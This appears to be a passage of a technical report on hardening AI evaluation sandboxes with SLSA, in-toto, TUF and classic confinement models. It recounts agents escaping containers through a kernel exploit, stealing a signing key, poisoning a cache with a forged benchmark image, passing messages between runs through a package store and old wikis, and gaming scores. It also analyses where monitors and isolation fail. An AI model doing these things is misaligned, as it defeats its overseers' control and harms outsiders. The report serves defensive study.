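SLSA, now at version 1.2, grades build services in levels. At Level 1, a package comes with provenance, which may be unsigned and is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted service writes and signs the provenance, so a user can detect later tampering. At Level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the code it runs. The SolarWinds compromise helped motivate these rules. Intruders took over the company's build service and made it add malicious code to every build.

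The specification defines the attacker's goal using two builds. A build with parameters *P* produces file *X*, and a build with different parameters *P′* produces file *Y*. The attacker wants provenance that records *Y* as the output of *P*. In an evaluation, *P* could be an attempt at `sheet-task` using only the approved packages, and *X* a failing score. *P′* could be the same attempt with a copied answer, and *Y* a passing score. The false provenance would show that the model passed using only the approved packages.

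In-toto, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, covers whole sequences of steps. The owner of a software project signs a layout that lists the steps, the people or machines allowed to perform each one, and the files that may pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests of its input and output files. A verifier compares these records with the layout and can detect whether someone skipped the tests or swapped a file between testing and release. In-toto also defines a general format for attestations, which SLSA recommends for its provenance.

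TUF assumes that an attacker may control the server that delivers the files. It divides the signing between four roles:

- The targets role signs the digests of the approved files.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version of each such file list, so the attacker can't combine an old list with a new one.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest, so the attacker can't hide updates for long.
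- The root role names the keys for all the roles and can replace them.

The client also records the version numbers it has seen and rejects older ones. So if a launcher got its list of trusted image digests through TUF, an agent with administrator access to the store could block the list but could not make the launcher accept a forged or outdated one.

TUF can require several keys for one role. If the root role needs three signatures out of five, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.12%. But that calculation fails if all five keys are stored in one place, such as the credential service that OpenAI's agents reached on July 19.

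### Drafts for environments and dependencies

An evaluator needs evidence about the sandbox and its packages as well as the output. SLSA is developing two more tracks (sets of levels for one part of the supply chain) that would cover the sandbox and its packages, but still listed both tracks as drafts in late November 2026.

| Track | Levels | What the evidence describes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
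| Build | 1 to 3 | How a package was built | Current |
| Source | 1 to 4 | How a version of the source code came about | Current, new in version 1.2 |
| Build Environment | 1 to 3 | The image and machine on which a build started | Draft |
| Dependency | 1 to 3 | How an outside package entered the company | Draft |

Under SLSA's Build Environment track, a Level 1 platform must verify an image's signed provenance before starting a build from it. An evaluation platform that did this would probably have refused the false CyberGym image. At Level 2, the platform also uses measurements taken during start-up to check that the machine started from that image. Level 3 adds evidence from the processor about the host that the machine runs on.

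The draft assumes full trust in the software inside the image and in anything installed later, and warns that malicious software with high privileges inside the environment might get around the protections. An agent can be in that position. On July 9, two OpenAI agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. A start-up check could have passed on both machines because the agents took control after start-up.

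SLSA's *Dependency Track* would make a package store more accountable. At Level 1, the store issues a record for each outside package it admits. At Level 2, it signs these records, verifies each package's integrity and handles the packages' own dependencies. At Level 3, sandboxes can get packages only from the store, and code in one package can't reach the signing key or affect whether another package is admitted.

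These rules guard against malicious packages and publishers. The draft explicitly assumes that the company doesn't run adversarial code on the platform that admits packages. None of its specific requirements limits what one client can leave in the store for another to read, so a store could reach Level 3 and still let clients pass messages to each other. The draft also lets the operator choose the scans and admission rules, so a store could admit a package that contains a benchmark's answer and accurately record the admission.

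### The isolation rules and the failures of 2026

SLSA Build Level 3 requires a platform to guarantee five kinds of isolation. The requirements are for build services, so they didn't apply to OpenAI's research platform, but each corresponds to something that went wrong there.

**No access to platform secrets.** The clearest violation was the theft of the package store's signing key on July 13. SLSA counts everything that can influence a build as part of the platform, which would include a store that supplies images and packages. It requires signing keys to be kept in a secure management system that builds can't reach. If OpenAI had kept the store's key in a separate device that signs on request without revealing it, agents running code on the store couldn't have copied the key. They might still have used the device to sign an administrator token while they controlled the store. Compliance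 would therefore have prevented the later use of the stolen key, but perhaps not the original takeover.

**No influence between simultaneous builds.** This rule addresses the kind of influence that the July message board allowed. Read literally, it would have required OpenAI to remove every place in the store where one run could write and another could read. But SLSA introduces the rules as protection against *unintended* influence, and requires that a build specifically request any outside influence. On that reading, an agent that lists directories to look for messages has requested them, so an auditor could reasonably approve a platform with the board still in place.

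The literal reading also has a gap. SLSA Level 3 allows builds to use the internet, so two builds can exchange messages through a public website. OpenAI's agents did this on old wikis, and a build service probably couldn't prevent it without restricting network access.

**No influence on later builds.** This rule forbids a build from affecting the environment of a later one, which SLSA explains as a requirement to create a fresh environment for each build. OpenAI already gave each run a fresh container, but agents on July 19 used key material that earlier agents had left in the store's cache. Whether this setup would have complied depends on whether the environment includes the store, and SLSA's guide for assessing platforms lists caches separately from build environments. Following SLSA's explanation alone would not have prevented the failure.

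**No poisoning of shared caches.** This requirement is the closest match, because agents put a false image into the store's cache under a trusted name. SLSA recommends that the name of each cache entry depend on all its inputs. It also requires that either only the trusted part of the platform can write to the cache or every entry has its own Level 3 provenance.

In OpenAI's case, the agents used a flaw to make the store write their image to the cache. A rule that only the store may write to the cache would not have stopped them, because the store did the writing. Provenance for each entry would have stopped them if the launcher had checked it, since their image didn't come from the approved build service.

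**No undeclared remote influence.** A platform may not open services that let outsiders influence a build, unless the provenance records every such interaction. After taking over the store's cloud systems on July 19, OpenAI's agents created public load balancers, which direct internet traffic to internal machines. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure. Preventing the theft of the credentials the agents used to open these services would have stopped them, but a rule about what the platform opens would not have.

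### What Level 3 leaves a hostile build free to do

The main limit, which SLSA itself states, is that Level 3 covers only "ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely". It doesn't require the platform to stop a producer from running a risky build, and a build may call an outside service that the platform doesn't control.

The SLSA specification assumes that some contributors will run arbitrary code in their own builds, and it protects other builds on the same platform from malicious ones. But it doesn't protect anything outside the platform from a malicious build, or stop two builds from working together if both are written to do so. Mythos 5 could have published its malicious package from a platform that met every Level 3 requirement.

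The limit makes sense for ordinary software. A producer who wants to distribute malware can put it in the source code, and a build service has no reliable way to judge the producer's intentions. But in an evaluation, the agent's intentions may be what the evaluator is trying to measure. SLSA also separates the producer, who decides what to build, from outsiders, whose code might attack the platform, and the agent acts like both.

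SLSA's lower levels rely partly on deterrence. Level 2 is meant to discourage people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. An agent faces no such penalty, and one that expects its run to end soon may have little reason to avoid detection. Even Level 3 guarantees only that an attacker would need to exploit a vulnerability "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". Between June 26 and July 13, OpenAI's agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

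SLSA also does not cover attacks on availability or the use of a platform for work other than builds. OpenAI had a version of each problem when its agents used a package store as a message board and overloaded it on July 4.

### Hermetic runs

The early alpha version of SLSA's *Requirements* included a stricter requirement for hermetic builds, which declare all their inputs in advance and run without network access. SLSA dropped it because it would have required substantial changes to both build platforms and individual builds. It may return in a future Level 4, together with pinned dependencies, a complete list of dependencies in the provenance, and reproducible builds, which produce exactly the same output from the same inputs.

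Hermetic operation matters more for an evaluation than for a build. An engineer can read a build's script and see most of what it will download, but nobody can list an agent's requests in advance. The operator can instead limit what the agent is able to request. SLSA permits outside influence that a build requests, but under this limit the agent can't request anything beyond the declared inputs. The limit also keeps out undeclared files that contain the answer, even if they are otherwise harmless.

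A hermetic run can still include package installation. For `sheet-task`, the operator would prepare a snapshot containing tabfix, its dependencies and any testing tools the agent might reasonably want. The platform would attach a read-only copy to each sandbox and give the agent no other connection. The installer would work as usual, and a request for a package outside the snapshot would return the same "not found" reply every time.

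OpenAI's incident is some evidence for removing the connection instead of filtering it. One of the agents that gained control of its virtual machine on July 9 tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package store, which the controls allowed it to contact. With a private snapshot and no shared store, it would have needed another way out.

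The model needs one connection to the sandbox. It usually runs on separate servers, and a program called the harness passes its commands to the sandbox and returns the output. The operator has to restrict this channel so that the agent can't use it to send requests of its own. The model's replies are also an input to the run, so the record needs to identify the checkpoint and sampling settings.

Hermetic runs don't help when the answer is already in the image or the snapshot, since both are declared inputs. They also don't suit tasks that measure how well an agent uses the live web. Some cybersecurity tasks need other machines, but the operator can put those inside the same sealed environment.

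### A provenance statement for one result

The statement below records run 417 of `sheet-task`, which used checkpoint C2 from the earlier training example. It follows SLSA's build provenance format, with shortened digests and simplified type names.

```json
{
  "type": "in-toto statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "result-417.json", "sha256": "9a3e..."}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
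  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "agent-evaluation-run v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "task": "sheet-task",
        "tokenBudget": 200000,
        "temperature": 1.0
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "model checkpoint C2", "sha256": "51d0..."},
        {"name": "environment image",   "sha256": "4be1..."},
        {"name": "package snapshot",    "sha256": "e72c..."},
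        {"name": "grader 3.2",          "sha256": "08fa..."}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "hermetic-evaluation-platform"},
      "metadata": {"invocationId": "run-417"},
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "request log", "sha256": "b36d..."},
        {"name": "transcript",  "sha256": "70c5..."}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

In the SLSA provenance for an evaluation run, the subject is the file that contains the score. The external parameters are the choices made by whoever started the run, and the resolved dependencies are the files it used. The builder field identifies the platform, which signs the whole statement.

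An evaluation has to be stricter than SLSA in two ways. The grader has to run outside the agent's sandbox, and the trusted part of the platform has to calculate the subject's digest. SLSA allows the code inside a build to report the digest of its own output, and explains that a false report does no harm because any build could have produced a given file by copying it, but a score has value only if the grader actually computed it.

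SLSA also requires only a best effort to list all dependencies. Its format doesn't directly record communication between a build and the platform's caches, because it treats the platform as trusted. If an agent had read answers from OpenAI's message board, the run's provenance could have followed the format without mentioning them. This is why the statement above includes a request log.

### A policy that rejects undeclared inputs

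A signed statement has no effect until someone checks it. Let *D* be the set of the four approved digests for this task, and *F* the set of digests of all files in the package snapshot. Let *R* be the set of dependencies in the statement, and *O* the set of digests of everything the request log shows the platform delivering to the sandbox. The verifier accepts a result only if

*R* = *D* and *O* ⊆ *F*,

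and if the following conditions also hold:

1. The signature comes from a key that the verifier trusts for the hermetic platform.
2. The result file has the digest given as the subject.
3. The external parameters match the approved values, with no extra fields.
4. The log and the transcript have the digests given in the statement.

Suppose the snapshot contains tabfix 1.4.2, and the agent requests version 1.5, which fixes the bug the agent is supposed to repair. On a correctly configured platform, the request fails and the run continues. If someone has left a route open to the company's shared store, the agent receives the newer file, and the log records its digest, `d90b...`. This digest isn't in *F*, so the verifier rejects the result even though every signature is valid. The verifier would also reject a run started with an extra parameter called `hint`, because SLSA advises verifiers to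 refuse external parameters they don't recognise.

The log has to include every reply, including directory listings and error messages, because OpenAI's agents wrote messages in directory names, which a check of file digests would miss. Because the snapshot never changes, the verifier can send the same requests to a clean copy and compare the replies. Any difference in their contents would mean that something besides the snapshot had supplied information.

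Such a policy can also bias the score if the evaluator discards rejected results. Suppose the policy rejects 30 of 200 runs, and 102 of the remaining 170 pass. Reporting 60% would assume that the rejected runs were typical, but agents may be more likely to look for outside help on difficult tasks. Without that assumption, the pass rate for all 200 runs could be from 51% (if all 30 would have failed) to 66% (if all 30 would have passed). An evaluator should publish the number of rejected runs with the score, and investigate those runs instead of repeating each one until it passes.

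SLSA warns about attackers who change the expected values, and suggests requiring two people to approve such changes. TUF would be a natural way to distribute these values to verifiers, since it was designed to keep a compromised server from replacing the files it serves.

Signing and storing the statements would take little compute or disk space. A platform with 3 million runs a day would need about 35 signatures a second, which a single modern processor can easily make. At 2 kilobytes each, the statements would take up about 6 gigabytes a day. Private snapshots and complete logs would probably need much more storage, though many sandboxes can read the same files from one disk as long as none of them can write to it.

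### Hardware evidence for outsiders

The statement shows what the platform recorded, so anyone who relies on it has to trust whoever runs the platform. That may be acceptable within a company, but a regulator or customer might want independent evidence.

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a measurement of the program they loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, proposes using this for AI evaluations. An auditor can then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the private test questions. The paper's prototype ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. *Atlas* (2025), by Marcin Spoczynski, Marcela Melara and Sebastian Szyller, covers more of a model's history, from training to deployment. It combines trusted hardware with signed records and public logs,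 and its developers tested it on two example pipelines.

These prototypes are most useful against a dishonest developer who claims to have tested one model but tested another. They offer less protection against an agent that misuses the services around it. If the measured program includes a connection to a shared package store, the hardware will correctly confirm that the approved program ran, even if the agent used the store to read messages from other runs. Trusted hardware therefore works best for a hermetic run, where the agent can reach only the measured program and its declared inputs.

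### An in-toto layout for training data

The evaluator also needs to keep test results and transcripts out of training data. A rule that rejects files labelled "evaluation" would be easy to defeat by renaming a file. A safer layout lists the only route by which files may enter the training store:

```text
step: approve-source      two reviewers must sign
  products:   CREATE raw/*
              DISALLOW *

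step: prepare             data preparation service signs
  materials:  MATCH raw/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM approve-source
              DISALLOW *
  products:   CREATE prepared/*
              DISALLOW *

step: load                training store signs
  materials:  MATCH prepared/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM prepare
              DISALLOW *
  products:   MATCH prepared/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM prepare
              DISALLOW *
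```

The in-toto framework calls the files that enter a step "materials" and the files that leave it "products". The verifier applies the rules in order. A MATCH rule accepts a file only if an earlier step recorded the same file with the same digest, and DISALLOW then rejects any files that are left. The DISALLOW rule is essential because in-toto otherwise permits files that no rule mentions.

If someone copies the transcript of run 417 into the `prepared` folder under a harmless name, verification fails. The preparation service never signed a record of producing that file, so MATCH doesn't accept it and DISALLOW rejects it. Verification also fails if someone replaces the contents of an approved file, because the digest changes. The evaluation platform's key isn't in the layout, so the platform's signature can't authorise anything for training.

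The layout can't prevent two reviewers from approving a transcript by mistake. An in-toto inspection, a check the verifier runs itself, could compare each incoming file with the digests in past evaluation statements, but it would catch only exact copies.

The training store also has to enforce verification by rejecting any file that hasn't passed. If an agent or employee can write to the store directly, a failed verification is only a warning after the fact. The store therefore needs credentials separate from those for the systems that agents use.

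The layout covers only files that someone loads as training data. OpenAI's research model could read messages in the package store during training without anyone adding them to a dataset. To prevent this, training sandboxes need their own read-only package snapshots, which the operator can admit through a similar layout.

### Comparing a shared store with a private copy

To prevent cache poisoning, SLSA requires the output of a build to be identical whether or not it uses the cache. A developer can test an evaluation in a similar way by running the same tasks with a shared store and with private copies, then comparing the results.

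Agents' output varies even under identical conditions because models choose their words partly at random, so the evaluator has to compare pass rates. The evaluator runs each task twice with the same checkpoint, image and token budget, once with a store shared with many other agents and once with a private copy filled from the same package list. The two kinds of run should happen at around the same time so that changes elsewhere in the system affect both.

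Tasks with the same result in both runs say nothing about which condition is better. Let *b* be the number of tasks that pass only with the shared store, and *c* the number that pass only with the private copy. The estimated effect of sharing on the pass rate across *n* tasks is

(*b* − *c*) / *n*,

and, if the runs are independent, a simple test of whether it could be chance is

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

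With 600 tasks, *b* = 70 and *c* = 50, the shared store appears to add 3.3 points. But *z* is 1.83, just below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the evaluator can't confidently rule out chance.

The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the effect, *d*, and the share of pairs with different results, *q*. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold, it is approximately

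*n* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − *d*²))² / *d*².

This formula also assumes that the runs are independent, yet the purpose of the test is to find out whether they influence one another. If one agent posts an answer and 50 others copy it, the evaluator has seen one event, not 50. The solution is to use many separate shared stores, each serving one group of runs, and treat the groups as the independent observations. If each store serves *m* tasks, and *ρ* is the correlation between the effects on two tasks in the same group, the required number of tasks grows by a factor of

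1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

For groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, this factor is 5.95. The table assumes that 20% of pairs have different results.

| Real effect on the pass rate | Tasks needed if runs are independent | Tasks needed in groups of 100 | Shared stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 920 | 10 |
| 5 points | 630 | 3,700 | 38 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 23,000 | 234 |

The correlation is a guess, and it could be much higher if a message board became popular. A pilot test with a few stores would give a better estimate.

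A null result would show that sharing probably didn't change the pass rate by more than the test could detect, but not that the runs were isolated. The attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved any agent's score, so a comparison of pass rates alone might have missed it. The evaluator should also compare what the agents wrote to the store and what they read from it.

Detecting rare behaviour also requires many stores. If no message board appears in any of 30 shared stores, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% per store, at the 95% confidence level. A short test could also miss channels that agents under different conditions might need days to discover.

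A positive result is easier to act on but has several possible causes. Agents may be passing answers to each other through the shared store, or the store may hold more packages than the private copy. The store could also lower scores by responding slowly or returning an outdated "not found" reply. A third group of runs can help separate these explanations by using a shared store that agents can read but can't change, even by making it fetch new files. If the higher pass rate disappears in this group, the advantage probably came from something other agents had put in the store.

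The test recreates the conditions that OpenAI's agents exploited, so the shared stores should have no connection to the internet or to other internal systems. The evaluator can fill them with packages beforehand and delete them afterwards, keeping a copy of their contents for study.

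## Rebuilding sandboxes to stop communication as well as tampering

Checking digests and signatures can stop an agent from altering a package that other agents install, but not from leaving messages for them. Researchers began to treat tampering and communication as separate problems in the 1970s, when many users shared one computer and didn't always trust each other's programs. This distinction helps explain why OpenAI's first repair of its package store failed within days.

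### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The operating system can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the program may still pass the data it was given to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. The customer can notice from wrong results that a program does its job badly, but usually sees no sign that it has leaked data.

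In an evaluation, the evaluator is the customer and the agent is the program to confine. Agents in other runs are in the owner's position, because they could use whatever gets out. Several of Lampson's examples have close counterparts in a package store:

| Lampson's example | Counterpart in a package store | Use by OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| The program writes to a permanent file that the owner can read | Notes inside stored files | From May 12 |
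| It creates a temporary file, and the owner checks whether the file exists | Directories whose names form messages | From July 8 |
| It opens or closes a file, and the owner tests whether the file is locked | Whether the cache holds a certain package | Agents could see what others had fetched |
| It uses the processor or disk more heavily, and the owner notices the computer slowing down | How quickly the store replies | None reported |

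In the file-locking example, the program has permission only to read. But the computer prevents programs from writing to a file while another program is reading it, so a second program can find out whether the file is open. The first program can therefore signal a yes or a no by opening or closing the file. With three such files, one for the data and two for synchronization, the programs can exchange any message one bit at a time.

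Lampson called the first three examples storage channels and the last a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information at all. Designers can close a storage channel fairly easily once they know about it, for instance by giving the confined program its own copy of a file. Finding the channels is harder, and Lampson doubted that anyone would have a rigorous way to identify all of them in even a moderately complex system.

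The simplest rule that guarantees confinement is total isolation, which forbids the program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because every program depends on the operating system. A weaker rule, transitivity, allows the program to call another if that one is also confined, or if the customer trusts it not to pass anything on. OpenAI's package store met neither condition, since it showed one agent's notes to the next.

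Lampson was concerned with programs that try to leak information, but agents can also open a communication channel by accident. During training, OpenAI found agents writing notes into shared infrastructure to help their own memory or to test a system. Other agents came across the notes, sometimes concluded that they weren't alone, and realised they could use the same service to collaborate.

### How much a package cache can carry

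Suppose a mirror offers 1,000 packages and starts with an empty cache. Agents can't upload anything, but they can install packages and see which ones the cache already holds. If they treat a cached package as a 1 and a missing one as a 0, the cache can be in 2^1000 different states and can carry up to

log₂(2^1000) = 1,000 bits.

This is enough for 125 characters of plain text, or seven secret strings of 32 hexadecimal characters. The agents would have to use the same encoding, but copies of one model may well choose the same one without communicating. If the mirror keeps 20 versions of every package, the limit rises to 20,000 bits.

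Ordinary use reduces the capacity. If earlier runs have already installed 400 of the packages, only 600 bits remain, and installations by unrelated agents add errors. Each package can also carry a bit only once, since it stays in the cache until someone wipes the cache. But senders can correct errors by repeating the message, and Lampson noted that a suitable code gets a message through any noisy channel, even if slowly.

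Hiding the list of cached packages doesn't fully solve the problem, because a cached package usually arrives faster than one the mirror has to fetch. The operator can instead load all 1,000 packages before any run begins and turn off fetching. The cache then has only one possible state, so it can carry log₂(1) = 0 bits of information between runs.

A fixed private snapshot for each run also carries no information between runs, and it closes more channels than a shared cache with fixed contents. The agent can install, delete or damage anything in its copy, but no other run reads that copy. A shared cache might still keep directories, logs or error records that its users can see.

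Some timing channels will remain wherever runs share hardware. Lampson's easier alternative to closing a covert channel is to limit its capacity. A limit of one bit per second would protect large files but not passwords. A 128-bit secret would leak in about two minutes, while the 731-megabyte private file that an agent brought in through OpenAI's store would take 185 years.

### Secrecy and integrity

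*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) studied military computers whose users had different clearances, and defined a security compromise as unauthorised access to information. The model that grew out of this work gives every program and file a security level. A program may read files at its own level or below and write to files at its own level or above, so it can't copy secrets to a lower level.

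Biba's model, from *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), addresses sabotage instead. One example is a database of transport routes that many ordinary programs use, but that military logistics would depend on in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single secrecy level can't express this, so Biba gave programs and files a separate integrity level. A public software package needs the same treatment.

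*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) states the two sets of rules in matching form. Here *s* is a running program, *o* is a file, *λ* is the secrecy level and *ω* is the integrity level.

| | Bell and LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| *s* may read *o* only if | *λ*(*s*) ≥ *λ*(*o*) | *ω*(*s*) ≤ *ω*(*o*) |
| *s* may write *o* only if | *λ*(*s*) ≤ *λ*(*o*) | *ω*(*s*) ≥ *ω*(*o*) |
| Information moves | Up | Down |
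| What the rules prevent | Secrets reaching people without clearance | Untrusted data reaching trusted files |

Sandhu points out that the models are mathematically the same if you invert one set of levels. But a system that enforces only one model provides only that model's kind of protection.

Supply chain frameworks, like Biba's model, mainly protect integrity. A launcher that refuses unsigned images applies Biba's read rule, and a store that accepts packages only from an approved build service applies his write rule. Even SLSA's requirement to keep signing keys secret mainly serves integrity, because it is meant to prevent forged provenance.

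The agents that replaced a trusted benchmark image broke Biba's write rule, because they changed a file with a higher integrity level than their own. The agents that used the July message board broke neither of Biba's rules, because they wrote to and read from an area at their own level. Bell and LaPadula's rules wouldn't have stopped this communication either if every run had the same label, because they restrict only flows between different labels.

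Each run therefore needs a label of its own. Sandhu describes an arrangement with a public class *L*, a set of isolated classes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, and a top class *H*. Information may flow only in these directions:

*L* → *A*ᵢ → *H*, and never *A*ᵢ → *A*ⱼ for *i* ≠ *j*.

In an evaluation, *L* would contain the approved packages, each *A*ᵢ would be one run, and *H* would contain the logs and scores that only the operator can read. Neither model covers covert channels, which Sandhu warns can carry several million bits per second if nobody has tried to reduce them.

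Biba's report also includes a method for tracing damage after a leak. Every program and file has a corruption level *c*. Whenever a program reads a file, its level becomes

min(*c*(*s*), *c*(*o*)),

and whenever it writes to a file, the file's level changes in the same way. Suppose approved packages have level 2 and anything written by an agent has level 1. A run that reads only approved packages stays at 2. A run that reads another agent's note drops to 1, and the evaluator knows to set its score aside. Because levels can only fall, almost everything on a long-lived computer would eventually reach the lowest one. Evaluation runs avoid this problem if each starts from fresh copies.

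### OpenAI's two repairs

| | July 5 and 6 | From July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Package store | Rebuilt, but still shared | Blocked, then removed from the research container service |
| Credentials | Shared credential removed from new containers | No store left to log in to |
| Network | Known vulnerable paths blocked and types of request restricted | All outbound access denied at first, and private links to WebCache deleted |
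| Sandbox | Container | Micro-virtual machine required |
| Next message board | July 8 | None reported |

The first repair improved protection against tampering but did not stop agents from communicating. They posted the first message on the new board about 63 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

Dividing the store into a few large parts would probably not have stopped agents from communicating, because runs that share a part can still exchange information through it. OpenAI's timeline records a two-way exchange between agents on a second copy of Artifactory on June 17.

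The second repair removed the shared service and strengthened the sandbox. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. On July 19, agents noticed that their machine's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw. They adapted a public exploit and used it to escape one of the store's containers and take control of the underlying machine. A micro-virtual machine is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an agent that takes over this kernel still has to escape the virtual machine. In Lampson's terms, this reduces the amount of shared software the operator has to trust.

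But an agent in a micro-virtual machine can still leave notes in a shared store it can connect to, so removing the store was the more important change for stopping communication.

The absence of a third board is weaker evidence that the second repair worked than the appearance of the second board is that the first repair failed. OpenAI made several changes together and blocked ExploitGym, the evaluation that had produced the July board. By July 23, it had also shut down the model family behind most of the messages. The second repair was therefore never tested as the first had been, with tens of thousands of agents working on the same benchmark as before.

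### OpenAI's plan and its progress

In August, OpenAI published a plan for its research environment that assumes an agent may take over a workload, a supporting service or a whole machine. The plan requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set at the surrounding cluster of machines. Workloads and compromised services shouldn't be able to change these controls.

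High-risk workloads are not allowed direct or "transitive" internet access, meaning access through another service. They can use only a service that supplies cached internet content for specific workflows. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads can use this service, including to fetch live pages. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach.

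The ban on transitive internet access is close to Lampson's transitivity rule, but OpenAI doesn't describe an equally explicit ban on messages between runs. The cached service could become another way for runs to communicate if it kept records that several of them could see. The plan relies more on detection for this risk. OpenAI lists unauthorised coordination between runs among the behaviours that may require escalation, and is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

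OpenAI also wants the monitors that read models' reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff who recognised the message board on June 27 would have found it much harder to justify their advice to let the evaluation continue. But the agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials within 26 minutes, so even a notification that met OpenAI's target could have come too late.

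On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the new containment, which includes offline environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the boundaries, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate across isolated tasks. OpenAI had already strengthened these environments after a well-studied failure, so the findings support Lampson's doubt that designers can list every channel in advance. They also show the value of testing for communication separately from escape.

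EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a further update from November 18. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, which had been a goal in August. EconoTimes adds that the July incident showed isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. The October findings are better evidence for this, because the environments weren't isolated from one another in July.

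### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same rules it follows internally. By default, cybersecurity evaluations must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, which the evaluator's software uses to exchange text with the model. Evaluators must keep the API keys outside the sandbox, so an agent can't take one and use it to run more copies of the model. They must also check this configuration before every evaluation.

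Before a set of runs begins, the model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape. It has no internet access, works under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and is told to stop and report if it escapes. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain flaw in any one run, the chance that at least one agent finds it is only 2% in 20 trial runs but over 99% in an evaluation of 5,000 runs.

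Evaluators must also confirm that each task is solvable. Every prompt has to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants these phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, as happened in the July incidents, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies.

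A monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while it works. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

These rules mainly protect outsiders from the agent. They would also prevent agents from using a remote package store as a message board, because a sandbox connected only to the model's API can't reach one. But Anthropic doesn't mention communication between runs, and two sandboxes without internet access may still share a disk or a mirror on the same machine. An evaluator could test for such channels by having one agent try to pass a random 20-bit number to an agent in another run. The receiver has only about a one in a million chance of guessing the number, so a single success would be strong evidence of a channel. Repeated failures wouldn't prove that none exists.

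Anthropic's security work addresses shared services more directly. In an effort that began in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. In a later review of recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

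### When a test needs the internet

These rules are hardest to apply to tests like the one Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5's unauthorised actions affected outsiders in 9 of 43 runs. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, and it didn't have to escape because the test included a network connection. Permitted and forbidden actions both used that connection, so blocking it would have stopped both. The evaluator therefore needed a way to judge each action.

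For such tests, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. Detection has to be highly reliable because, at the rate in the institute's test, 1,000 runs would include about 209 with harmful actions, and a monitor that caught 95% of them would miss about 10. Catching a run also helps only if the monitor acts before the harmful request leaves the sandbox, as a classifier does when it checks each command before it runs.

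A monitor that caught every attack might still not keep runs separate, because agents could leave each other messages on public pages, as OpenAI's agents did on old wikis. An evaluator can permit fewer sites, but any permitted site that stores something about its visitors is another possible channel.

A recorded copy of the relevant web pages avoids this problem and works for tests of research skills, as long as the agent needs only the saved pages. It doesn't work for testing whether an agent can open an account, respond to a changing service or deal with a real person. For those tests, the evaluator can build simulated sites inside the sandbox, which are less realistic, or run the agent without confinement and rely on supervision.

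### Three ways to supply packages

Most coding tasks don't need the live internet, but many need packages. The table compares a shared mirror that fetches new packages on request, a vetted read-only snapshot for each run, and an image that already includes the packages.

| | Shared live mirror | Snapshot per run | No package access after the image is built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between runs | Possible through files, names, records or fetches | None through package contents | None through package contents |
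| Route to the internet | Through the mirror | None | None |
| Effect of one poisoned cache entry | Can reach many runs | No shared cache to poison | No shared cache to poison |
| Answers within reach | Any that the public registry holds | Any that the vetting missed | Any left in the image |
| Storage | One shared copy | One copy per machine, plus each run's changes | Larger images |
| Age of packages | Current | Date of the last refresh | Date of the image |
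| Realism | Close to ordinary development | Close, if the snapshot has what the agent needs | The agent can't add a tool |

Neither isolated design removes timing channels between runs on the same hardware. A malicious or unsuitable package that passes vetting will reach every run that uses the same snapshot or image, so vetting still needs to include checks of digests, signatures and provenance.

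Storage is the most obvious objection to private snapshots. Suppose a job runs 32,000 sandboxes at once and the snapshot takes up 50 gigabytes. Separate full copies would need 1,600 terabytes. But the sandboxes on one machine can read the same fixed copy while the system saves each agent's changes separately. With 200 machines and half a gigabyte of changes per run, the total is

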